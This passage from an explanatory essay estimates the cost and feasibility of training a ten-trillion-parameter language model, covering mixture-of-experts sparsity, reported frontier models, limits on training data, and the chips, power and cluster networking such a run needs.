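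By late 2026, the abilities that people feared had arguably arrived. A model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and most people in 2022 would have expected a "terrifying" model to do at least that. gw infers from OpenAI's chart that the model was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, so a model like this almost certainly cost far more than $20 million.

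The prediction therefore failed for the first models with such abilities. The commenter had given the reason in the same reply, writing that more computation always improves a model, so the budget sets the cost. When algorithms improved, the leading labs kept spending more and built better models.

The prediction is more accurate for companies that follow later. In the 45 months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2026, the computation needed to match it would have fallen 41-fold at Ho and colleagues' central rate, and 9-fold at their slow rate. Even without cheaper hardware, matching GPT-4 would then cost 1.4 to 6 times as much as OPT-175B, which is a small multiple. If the computation needed had only halved, it would still cost 28 times as much.

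A model that matches the 10T Chinchilla in loss would cost $0.3–3 billion, still well above the limit and roughly 150 to 1,500 times the cost of OPT-175B.

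## Ten trillion parameters in a sparse model

By late 2026, company statements and news reports described several models with about ten trillion parameters. These models are almost certainly sparse, so training one takes far less computation than training a Chinchilla-style model of the same size.

### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a transformer compares the tokens with one another, then puts each token through a feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router uses the numbers that represent a token to score every expert. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The router learns during training with the rest of the model, so engineers do not decide which expert handles which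 text.

Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, for example, has 512 experts and uses eight of them for each token, according to *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes on the company's models. That is 1.6% of the experts, but the model uses 3.5% of its parameters on each token (35 billion out of one trillion) because some parts, such as those that compare tokens, process every token.

An expert that the router does not choose does no arithmetic for that token. The formula for training computation therefore counts only the active parameters:

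C = 6 × active parameters × tokens

The inactive parameters still have to be in memory, since the next token may need them. Total parameters determine how much memory a model takes up, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic it does.

### Microsoft's MAI-Base-2

In October 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2, one of the few very large models for which outsiders can calculate the training cost from published figures. It has 2.8 trillion total and 80 billion active parameters, so it is 35-fold sparse, and Microsoft trained it on 50 trillion tokens. That took

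6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would have needed 35 times as much computation as MAI-Base-2 to train on the same text. MAI-Base-2 has about seven times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3, which is dense, but took only about 60% as much computation.

Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the run lasted 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is 14.6 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $6.62 an hour each, the rate used for the 10T Chinchilla's middle estimate, would cost $97 million. Microsoft owns its chips, and by the method used earlier, depreciation and electricity would come to about $46 million.

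Dividing the computation by the chip time gives about 460 trillion useful operations per second for each chip. This is about 20% of the chip's 16-bit peak, half the utilisation assumed for the dense 10T Chinchilla. At the same rent, 10¹⁸ FLOP therefore cost $4.00 for MAI-Base-2 and would cost $2.04 for the Chinchilla.

Sparse models tend to use chips less efficiently. The experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back, and there is less arithmetic to do once it arrives. Nvidia says this communication increasingly limits large training runs. But Nvidia's own record for training a sparse model, set with DeepSeek-V3 on the newer GB300, is 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip, 3.6 times the speed of MAI-Base-2. Sparsity alone does not explain Microsoft's low figure. The 38 days may include interruptions, and the formula leaves out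 the work of comparing tokens, which is a larger share of the total when few parameters are active.

The AI start-up Magic's costs fall between the two prices. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* gives a cost of about $0.5 million on GB200s for half of GPT-3's training computation, and about $4 million for ten times as much computation. These work out at $3.20 and $2.50 per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### How much computation sparsity saves

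Counting active parameters shows how much computation a sparse model takes, but a sparse model with 2.8 trillion parameters isn't as good as a dense one of the same size trained on the same text. A fair comparison is between sparse and dense models that reach the same loss.

Researchers have extended DeepMind's loss formula to make this comparison. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), by Abnar and colleagues, defines sparsity S as the share of experts that are inactive, so a model that uses one expert in eight has S = 0.875. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) gives their formula as

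L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N counts all the parameters, active or not. Without the third and fourth terms, this is DeepMind's formula. The third term depends only on sparsity, and the fourth lets the effect of sparsity vary with model size.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* fitted this formula to a new set of runs, with a slightly different definition of sparsity. At each of five training budgets, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss, and the model that achieved it had more total parameters and fewer active ones. But these budgets count only arithmetic. If a very sparse model leaves its chips waiting for data, as MAI-Base-2 may have done, part of the saving in arithmetic will not reduce the cost of training.

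In 2026 a LessWrong member who writes about AI hardware used graphs by Abnar and colleagues to estimate how much less computation a sparse model needs than a dense one to reach the same loss. The estimated reduction was a factor of about 3 at 8-fold sparsity (one parameter in eight active) and about 6 at 30-fold sparsity.

A separate set of experiments supports these numbers. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by Tian and colleagues, predicts a more than sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.1% of its parameters active (32-fold sparsity). In their law, the saving depends mainly on a power of the active share. A sevenfold saving at 32-fold sparsity implies an exponent of 0.56 (32^0.56 is about 7), which gives a 3.2-fold saving at 8-fold sparsity.

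Tian and colleagues also found that the saving grows with the training budget. If that continues, the saving would be well above sevenfold for a run a million times larger. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests instead that adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents, which would make the saving about the same factor at every budget. Nobody has published a comparison near the scale of the 10T Chinchilla, so the calculations below use constant factors of 3 and 6. Both are above the twofold saving that Gundlach and colleagues assumed in their example.

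By the LessWrong member's reading, sparsity also raises the best number of training tokens per active parameter by about the same factor as the saving, to three times the dense ratio at 8-fold sparsity and six times at 30-fold. Meta found a dense ratio of about 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3, so the sparse ratios would be about 120 and 240.

The table applies these ratios to a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth of what the 10T Chinchilla model requires. With r tokens per active parameter, the budget is C = 6r × (active parameters)², so the number of active parameters is √(C / 6r).

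| | Dense | 8-fold sparse | 30-fold sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per active parameter | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Active parameters | 2.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 0.95 trillion |
| Total parameters | 2.3 trillion | 10.8 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
| Training tokens | 93 trillion | 161 trillion | 228 trillion |
| Dense computation for the same loss | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

The sparser model performs better for the same amount of computation but needs almost two and a half times as much text as the dense one. A lab short of text would therefore gain less from sparsity than the last row suggests.

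Microsoft went much further than these ratios, training MAI-Base-2 on 625 tokens per active parameter, probably because a model with few active parameters is cheaper to use after training. The ratio to total parameters was 18, close to Chinchilla's 20, but that is a coincidence, because the Chinchilla rule is for dense models.

### Why models might reach ten trillion parameters in 2026

The same LessWrong member used these ratios to estimate how large the leading models of 2026 would be. The argument combines a limit on model size, set by how fast chips can read their memory, with an estimate of how much computation a lab could use for training.

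A chatbot generates one token at a time for each user, and a large service does this for many users at once. Together, these tokens use nearly all the experts, so the chips must read almost the whole model from memory at each step. They also read stored data from each user's conversation. The estimate allocates half the memory to the model and half to the conversations.

A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 14 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and the chips take 24 milliseconds to read all of it. Suppose a model takes up half the memory of each of N racks. Each token passes through the racks in turn, spending 12 milliseconds in each while the chips read the parameters. Reading the user's share of the conversation data adds 12 milliseconds in total, however many racks there are, so one pass takes 12 × (N + 1) milliseconds.

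The LessWrong member assumed that users want up to 80 tokens per second, and that models run three times faster by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. One pass can then take at most 37.5 milliseconds (3/80 of a second). Two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so two is the maximum. Half the memory of two racks is 14 terabytes, and a parameter stored in 4 bits takes half a byte, so the largest practical model has about 27 trillion parameters. The GB300 has more memory but takes longer to read all of it (36 milliseconds), so only one rack is fast enough and the largest practical model has 20 trillion parameters.

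Under the same assumptions, two older servers with eight H100s each can hold only about 1.3 trillion parameters. By this estimate, the leading labs of 2024 had enough computation to train a model with 4.2 trillion parameters but could not have run it for users at a reasonable speed. The new racks removed that obstacle, which would explain why reports of ten-trillion-parameter models began to appear in 2026.

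The training estimate assumes 200,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the total compute is 200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 8-fold sparsity (the middle column of the table), that is enough to train a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters and roughly ten trillion in total. The model would fit in a single GB200 rack.

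At the rental prices used earlier, this run would cost $2.7 billion in 16-bit arithmetic and about half that in 8-bit. If it used its chips as inefficiently as MAI-Base-2's training run did, it would cost $5.2 billion.

The estimate of ten trillion assumes 8-fold sparsity, which matches rumours about GPT-4, but another forum member disputed this assumption. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, is about 30-fold sparse, and most other open models are around 20-fold. The LessWrong member replied that Chinese labs choose high sparsity because they lack the chips to train and run models with many active parameters. When available memory limits the total parameter count, more active parameters make a better model, so a lab with enough chips should prefer lower sparsity.

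MAI-Base-2 is some evidence against that reply, because Microsoft has plenty of chips and still chose 35-fold sparsity. A model with ten trillion total parameters and 30-fold sparsity would have 333 billion active parameters and, at 240 tokens per active parameter, would train on 80 trillion tokens. Training would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs about $330 million in rented compute. Training budgets for models described as having "ten trillion parameters" can therefore differ by a factor of eight, or more if the lab departs from the best ratio.

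The ratio of 40 tokens per parameter is also doubtful. Czech and colleagues found a 60% bias in Meta's method, and correcting the ratio for it would raise the 8-fold sparse model to 2.1 trillion active and 17 trillion total parameters, still just below the limit for one GB300 rack.

The LessWrong member extended the estimate to later years by assuming that a leading AI company will have 10 gigawatts of computing equipment by the end of 2027 and will use about a third of it for one training run:

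| Year | Training computation | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

From 2027 the models are larger than the ratios above suggest, because the estimate assumes that text runs short and labs compensate with more parameters. If these numbers are right, one training run in 2028 will use more computation than a 10T Chinchilla would need, four years before the end of the ten-year period the verdict covers. The numbers from 2027 onwards are much less certain than those for 2026, since they depend on data centres that companies have yet to build.

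### The reported ten-trillion-parameter models

No company has released a model and confirmed that it has ten trillion parameters. The best evidence that someone is training one comes from Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. On 8 April 2026 he said that xAI's Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk is in a position to know, but his announcement shows only that a run was under way, and his schedules have slipped.

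Musk said in November 2025 that xAI's next major model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by 7 December. Musk has not said whether the 6- or the 10-trillion-parameter model will become Grok 5. In the meantime xAI used a smaller model, Grok 4.5, which has a base of 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

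Engineers spent six to eight months rewriting xAI's training software, which may have contributed to the delay. On 10 November Musk said Grok 5 might need another two or three months, which would mean early 2027.

The evidence for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is weaker. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* adds that the newspaper could not verify the details and that the final size might change. The model was then in pretraining, which typically takes three to six months, so ByteDance could have finished that stage by the end of the year. Alibaba has said it plans to build models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, but this does not show that it has started training one.

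Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models. The Financial Times cited industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. The LessWrong member guessed 10 trillion for Mythos, based on the memory capacity of the Google chips Anthropic was probably using, and 6 to 7 trillion for "Spud", the OpenAI model behind GPT-5.6. Forum users have repeated a rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion.

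These guesses are not independent. The LessWrong member treated Musk's announcement as evidence about the whole industry, reasoning that xAI relies on scale and would have built a larger model if its rivals had. Another participant noted that Nvidia's chief executive had used a 2-trillion-parameter model as an example in a 2026 presentation, and thought it might represent the GPT-5 series.

| Developer | Total parameters | Basis | Status |
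|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 6 trillion and 10 trillion | Statement by Musk | In training in April 2026, unreleased in early December |
| ByteDance | Up to 10 trillion | Unnamed people cited by the Financial Times | In pretraining in August 2026, size not final |
| Alibaba | 5–10 trillion | Company plan | Planned |
| Anthropic (Mythos 5) | 8 or 10 trillion | Outside guesses | In use, size undisclosed |
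| OpenAI (Spud) | 6–7 trillion | Outside guess | In use, size undisclosed |

None of these reports gives the number of active parameters, but the models are probably sparse. Nvidia says the leading labs have converged on mixtures of experts. A dense model would also take too long to train. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre is equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Training a 10T Chinchilla there in 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation, would take about 18 months, even if the data centre did nothing else. Colossus II was training seven models at once, and it also supplies computing power to Anthropic.

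### The largest training runs so far

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one twenty-sixth of what the 10T Chinchilla needs. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the LessWrong estimate, would be 2.6 times as large as Grok 4's, which is plausible for 2026. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold growth a year, leading runs grow that much in about seven months.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, told employees that MAI-Base-2 performs better than Spud and used a quarter of the computation, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Since MAI-Base-2 used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, his statement suggests that Spud used about 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of the LessWrong member's estimate.

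Suleyman wanted to show Microsoft's model in a good light, but he also said the comparison used technical information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models. An outsider working from memory sizes and power supplies has no comparable information. If Suleyman was counting chip time rather than FLOP, and OpenAI used its chips twice as efficiently, Spud would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still far below the outside estimate.

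Spud could still have trillions of parameters. With 10²⁶ FLOP and the ratios above, the best model would have about 3 trillion in total at 8-fold sparsity and almost 8 trillion at 30-fold.

| Model | Training computation | Share of a 10T Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-2 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.2% |
| Spud, from Suleyman's statement | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.7% |
| Grok 4, estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4% |
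| Ten trillion parameters, 8-fold sparse | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10% |

### Whether any of these is a 10T Chinchilla

A 10T Chinchilla is dense, so none of these models is one. The 8-fold sparse model would train on 160 trillion tokens, not far below the 216 trillion under the Chinchilla rule, but it would use only 1.3 trillion parameters on each token.

The 8-fold sparse model comes closer in loss. With a threefold saving from sparsity, its 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP are equivalent to 3.9 × 10²⁷ in a dense model, enough to train a Chinchilla-style model with 5.5 trillion parameters. The 30-fold sparse version with ten trillion parameters would match a dense model with only 2.7 trillion.

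Better text and tokenisers could close the rest of the gap for the 8-fold model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that together they improve efficiency by up to a factor of five. The full fivefold gain would raise the model's effective compute to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, above the 1.3 × 10²⁸ that a 10T Chinchilla needs. The 30-fold model would reach only 5 × 10²⁷. If xAI's larger model or Mythos 5 resembles the 8-fold model, it may already predict text as well as the model the asker feared in 2022, but we can't tell from its parameter count alone.

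## Whether the data, chips and power exist

One of the two people who priced the 10T Chinchilla in 2022 also said there was not enough text to train it. The model needs about 216 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Microsoft used to train MAI-Base-2. Microsoft's 50 trillion tokens were one of the largest training sets any company had disclosed by late 2026.

Another LessWrong commenter roughly estimated how much training data was available: 10 trillion tokens from all the books ever published (100 million books of 100,000 tokens each), 3 trillion from thirty years of scientific papers, and 90 trillion from ten years of YouTube, assuming ten tokens per second of video. The largest source was Google's copy of the web, at about 300 trillion tokens, a guess scaled up from the number of posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. The commenter concluded that Google had enough data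 to train a 10T Chinchilla, and later that about ten organisations could collect enough.

### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) makes a more careful estimate, later updated to describe the web of 2024. It starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, those pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion.

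| Source | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 trillion tokens | 100–260 trillion |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 trillion tokens | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion tokens | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

Labs discard most web text because training on it makes models worse or adds nothing. Villalobos and colleagues were 95% confident that a lab could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without significantly harming the model. At the median estimate of the indexed web's size, that leaves 51–204 trillion tokens. The claim that there wasn't enough text was therefore roughly right about good public text that a lab uses only once, although the wide interval means there could easily be several times as much.

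Closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps hold about another quadrillion. But Villalobos and colleagues point out that training on this text would seriously violate users' privacy, and that the text is split among competing companies. Paying people to write more would not help much. They calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or about 88 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

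Copyright law could also make some of the best text unavailable for training. In a 2024 study of how far AI training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI judged that copyright law was unlikely to reduce the total supply of text by much, partly because individual bloggers rarely sue. Books and newspapers are more likely to become unavailable, since publishers can demand payment or afford to go to court.

### What repeated text is worth

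A lab that runs short of text can train on the same text several times. The Chinchilla rule assumes that every token is new, so the lab needs to know how much a second or fifth pass improves the model compared with new text.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that a few passes cost almost nothing compared with new text, but that the benefit then fades. They fitted this formula:

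effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how fast repetition loses its value. The result never exceeds U × (1 + R*), however many passes the lab makes. Villalobos and colleagues derived a ceiling of 3 to 15 times the original text from this work.

A lab with 100 trillion good tokens could match a run on 216 trillion unique ones by repeating its data. It would need 2.2 passes if repetition can make the data worth at most 15 times its size, or 2.7 passes if the limit is 3 times. Repeated tokens take as much computation as new ones, so the lab would need 2% to 27% more FLOP than a run on 216 trillion unique tokens. With only 51 trillion good tokens, it would need 4.7 passes under the higher limit, and no number of passes would be enough under the lower one.

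This formula leaves out the possibility that repetition does harm. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to one billion parameters, making up to 16 passes. They kept DeepMind's loss formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

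P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. More detailed versions fitted better and showed each extra pass doing more damage than the last. Past a certain point, a lab does better to train a larger model with fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay, a method that pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%.

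A 10T Chinchilla would have much less opportunity to memorise its data than a model in one of Lovelace and colleagues' tests, because it would have fewer parameters per distinct token (N/U). The test model had 2.2 billion parameters and trained on 500 million distinct tokens, a ratio of 4.4. With 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion distinct tokens, the ratio would be 0.1.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing each repeated run with runs on new text. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half at about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D counts all training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. For the 10T Chinchilla, with 21.6 tokens per parameter, this gives 5.6 passes. Two or three passes over 100 trillion tokens would be well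 below that.

They also found that repeating text raises the loss, compared with the same amount of new text, by 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is R × N/U. Extended to ten trillion parameters, this formula gives a penalty of 0.0016 bits per byte for two passes over 108 trillion tokens, or about 0.004 in the per-token loss used for the Chinchilla formula. But the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that doubling new text from 108 to 216 trillion tokens improves the loss by only 0.003, so the second pass would be worthless if both formulas hold at this scale.

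The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The penalty is smaller than the 0.002 bits per byte that Chai and Xiong could reliably detect, and the largest model used to fit the formula had 361 million parameters, 28,000 times fewer than the 10T Chinchilla. Even if the conclusion is right, the difference in loss is tiny.

Other methods get more out of each token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random parts of the training text from the model and estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. At that rate, 166 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 216 trillion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a 5.17-fold data saving from combining several methods, including stronger regularisation (such as weight decay, which limits overfitting) and averaging the predictions of several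 separately trained models. But that experiment used 200 million tokens, about a millionth of what the 10T Chinchilla needs, and training several ten-trillion-parameter models would multiply the cost.

### Images, video and synthetic text

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the internet has about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video. Counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens adds roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the indexed web. The conversion rate is very uncertain, with plausible values from 2 to 290 tokens. Villalobos and colleagues used their own conversion and got 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video.

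These figures measure the quantity of data, and it is unclear how much training on pictures improves a model's language ability. One commenter in the 2022 discussion expected photographs to contain far less useful information than text because they show little of how one event leads to another. Another pointed out that much of what a model could learn from the internet's videos is also in its text. A lab that used video to make up for a shortage of text might get a model that is good at recognising scenes but no better at writing or reasoning.

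AI models can also write training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But a model trained repeatedly on the output of other models may lose the variety of human writing. Synthetic text has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

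Epoch AI roughly estimated that generating a full training set of high enough quality synthetic text would take about as much computation as training on it. A 10T Chinchilla trained entirely on synthetic text would then cost about $54 billion in rent instead of $27 billion. If only half of the training set had to be synthetic, the extra cost would be about $13 billion.

### Larger shortages in sparse models

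The LessWrong member's projection of model sizes up to 2031 assumes that a lab could gather 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them text. A 10T Chinchilla would need only 8% more than that. The projected models need far more tokens per active parameter, an estimated 240, because they are sparse.

| Projected model | Tokens wanted | Shortfall | Passes over 200 trillion tokens | Extra active parameters |
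|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 900 trillion | 4.5-fold | 2.1 | 2.1-fold |
| 2031 | 3,000 trillion | 15-fold | 3.9 | 3.9-fold |

The estimate splits each data shortfall equally between repeating data and enlarging the model. The 2028 shortfall is a factor of 4.5, whose square root is about 2.1. The lab therefore makes the model 2.1 times larger than it would with enough data and trains it on 2.1 times fewer tokens, which keeps the total computation the same. It gets those 420 trillion tokens by making 2.1 passes over the available data.

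Chai and Xiong's experiments suggest relying more on repetition. When they fixed the amount of distinct text and increased the computation, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed only slightly below its usual value. Repeating the text therefore made up for nearly all of the shortage, until the loss stopped improving at five or six passes. Lovelace and colleagues favor larger models and fewer passes, which is closer to the LessWrong rule. All these experiments used small models, so the best response to a 15-fold shortage is unknown.

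### Two data centres that could do the computation

Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, making it the largest known AI data centre. The previous section's estimate of 18 months to train a 10T Chinchilla assumed 700,000 H100s, an older figure for the largest site. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

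An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The length of the run in days is

FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At 40% utilisation, 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take:

| Data centre | H100-equivalents | 16-bit run | 8-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 253 days | 127 days |
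| Hyperion, expected January 2028 | 3.7 million | 103 days | 51 days |

Enough chips to train a 10T Chinchilla therefore already exist in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts total sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Together, at the same utilisation, those chips could finish the 16-bit run in 19 days.

The estimated training time at Colossus 2 may be too short. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts. At SemiAnalysis' ratio of 48,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts, that is enough for about 454,000 chips, which would take about a year to complete the 16-bit run. The amount of computation is also uncertain. If the model needed 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the highest estimate, training would take almost five years at Colossus 2 in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly a year at Hyperion even in 8-bit.

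### Power for the run

The 930,000 B200s needed to finish the run in 180 days in 16-bit arithmetic would draw nearly 2 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre by power in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with 1.037 gigawatts. Training in 8-bit at the same utilisation would halve the power needed to about 1 gigawatt, which New Carlisle could supply, though it has different chips.

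Companies plan to finish several larger sites by 2028. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin at 2,263 megawatts, New Carlisle at 1,925 and OpenAI's site in New Mexico at 1,750. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a company that started one in December 2026 could expect to finish it around the beginning of 2029.

Expanding the electricity grid can take longer. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years and that new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so a company can save time by generating power on site. Two gigawatts is small compared with the country's roughly 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the country clearly has enough power, but a company might struggle to get that much in a particular place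 by a particular date.

### Whether the chips can work as one cluster

A single training run may not be able to use all of a data centre's computing power. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and have the same owner or operator. It notes that these buildings "may or may not be networked together". The owner may also use the chips for several jobs at once, as xAI did at Colossus 2.

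Engineers can connect separate buildings, or even distant sites, to train one model. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres. *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter's survey of the largest campuses, says the industry is increasingly focused on training across buildings and campuses, and cites Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus as examples.

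Epoch AI's 2024 study provides the numbers to test this for a 10T Chinchilla. During training, the chips divide up a batch of text, each calculates how to adjust the parameters, and they combine their results before starting the next batch. GPT-4 is rumoured to have used batches of 60 million tokens. At that size, 216 trillion tokens make 3.6 million batches, or one about every six seconds for 253 days.

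To combine results, each site has to transfer roughly twice the size of the model, or 160 trillion bits at 8 bits per parameter. A large network switch in 2024 handled 51.2 trillion bits a second, so the transfer would take 3.1 seconds, about half the time available. With 16 switches it would take 0.2 seconds. Signals take another 0.11 seconds to travel twice around a fibre loop connecting data centres across the United States. A lab could therefore spread the run over several distant sites if it paid for enough network equipment.

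Communication inside the cluster is a harder problem. Finishing a larger run in the same time takes more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. The arithmetic in each piece shrinks faster than the data the chips must exchange, so the chips eventually spend much of their time waiting for data. Larger batches would give each chip more work, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each update.

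Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated these effects for three-month runs. For a dense model on H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once the run reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A 10T Chinchilla model is just under that threshold. For sparse models, the threshold was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Runs above about 10³¹ FLOP could not finish in three months at any utilisation, because layers and batches must be processed in sequence and each step takes a minimum amount of time.

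In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the threshold grows with the square of the training time. Extending the run from three months to 253 days would raise it almost eightfold to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than ten times what the 10T Chinchilla needs. They warn that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, mostly because nobody knows how large batches can get. Faster connections between chips would also raise the threshold. When they simulated a network that linked all the H100s as fast as those inside one server, the three-month threshold rose to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nvidia's newer racks are a step toward such a network, linking 72 chips instead of 8.

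Their simulation left out hardware failures, which they called "nontrivial but likely manageable" for clusters of a million chips. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 660,000 B200s, roughly equal to Colossus 2, would be interrupted about every five minutes.

Engineers normally save a copy of the model at intervals and restart from the latest copy after a failure. If restarting takes longer than five minutes and the whole cluster stops for every fault, the run would make almost no progress. A 10T run would need software that isolates the faulty chips and lets the others continue. No company has described a run on this many chips, so handling failures is one of the less certain parts of the case that the model can be trained.

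### How long a run can last

A company with fewer chips could simply train for longer, but after a certain point it would do better to wait. Suppose a lab wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time, but the lab can buy better chips and use better algorithms. If progress multiplies the effective compute available per day by e^g each year, then a run lasting t years gives a total proportional to

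t × e^(−gt)

This is highest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumed that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the rates of progress gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

The 16-bit run at Colossus 2 would take 8.3 months, just under this limit. A company with half as many chips could still train the model in about 17 months, but by then a rival that started later could have a better model for the same money. The limit assumes that the company cannot upgrade its methods during the run.

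### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. A run of that size is 15 times as large as a 10T Chinchilla. The study estimated separately how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 | Low end compared with a 10T Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with several sites working together | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.5 times |
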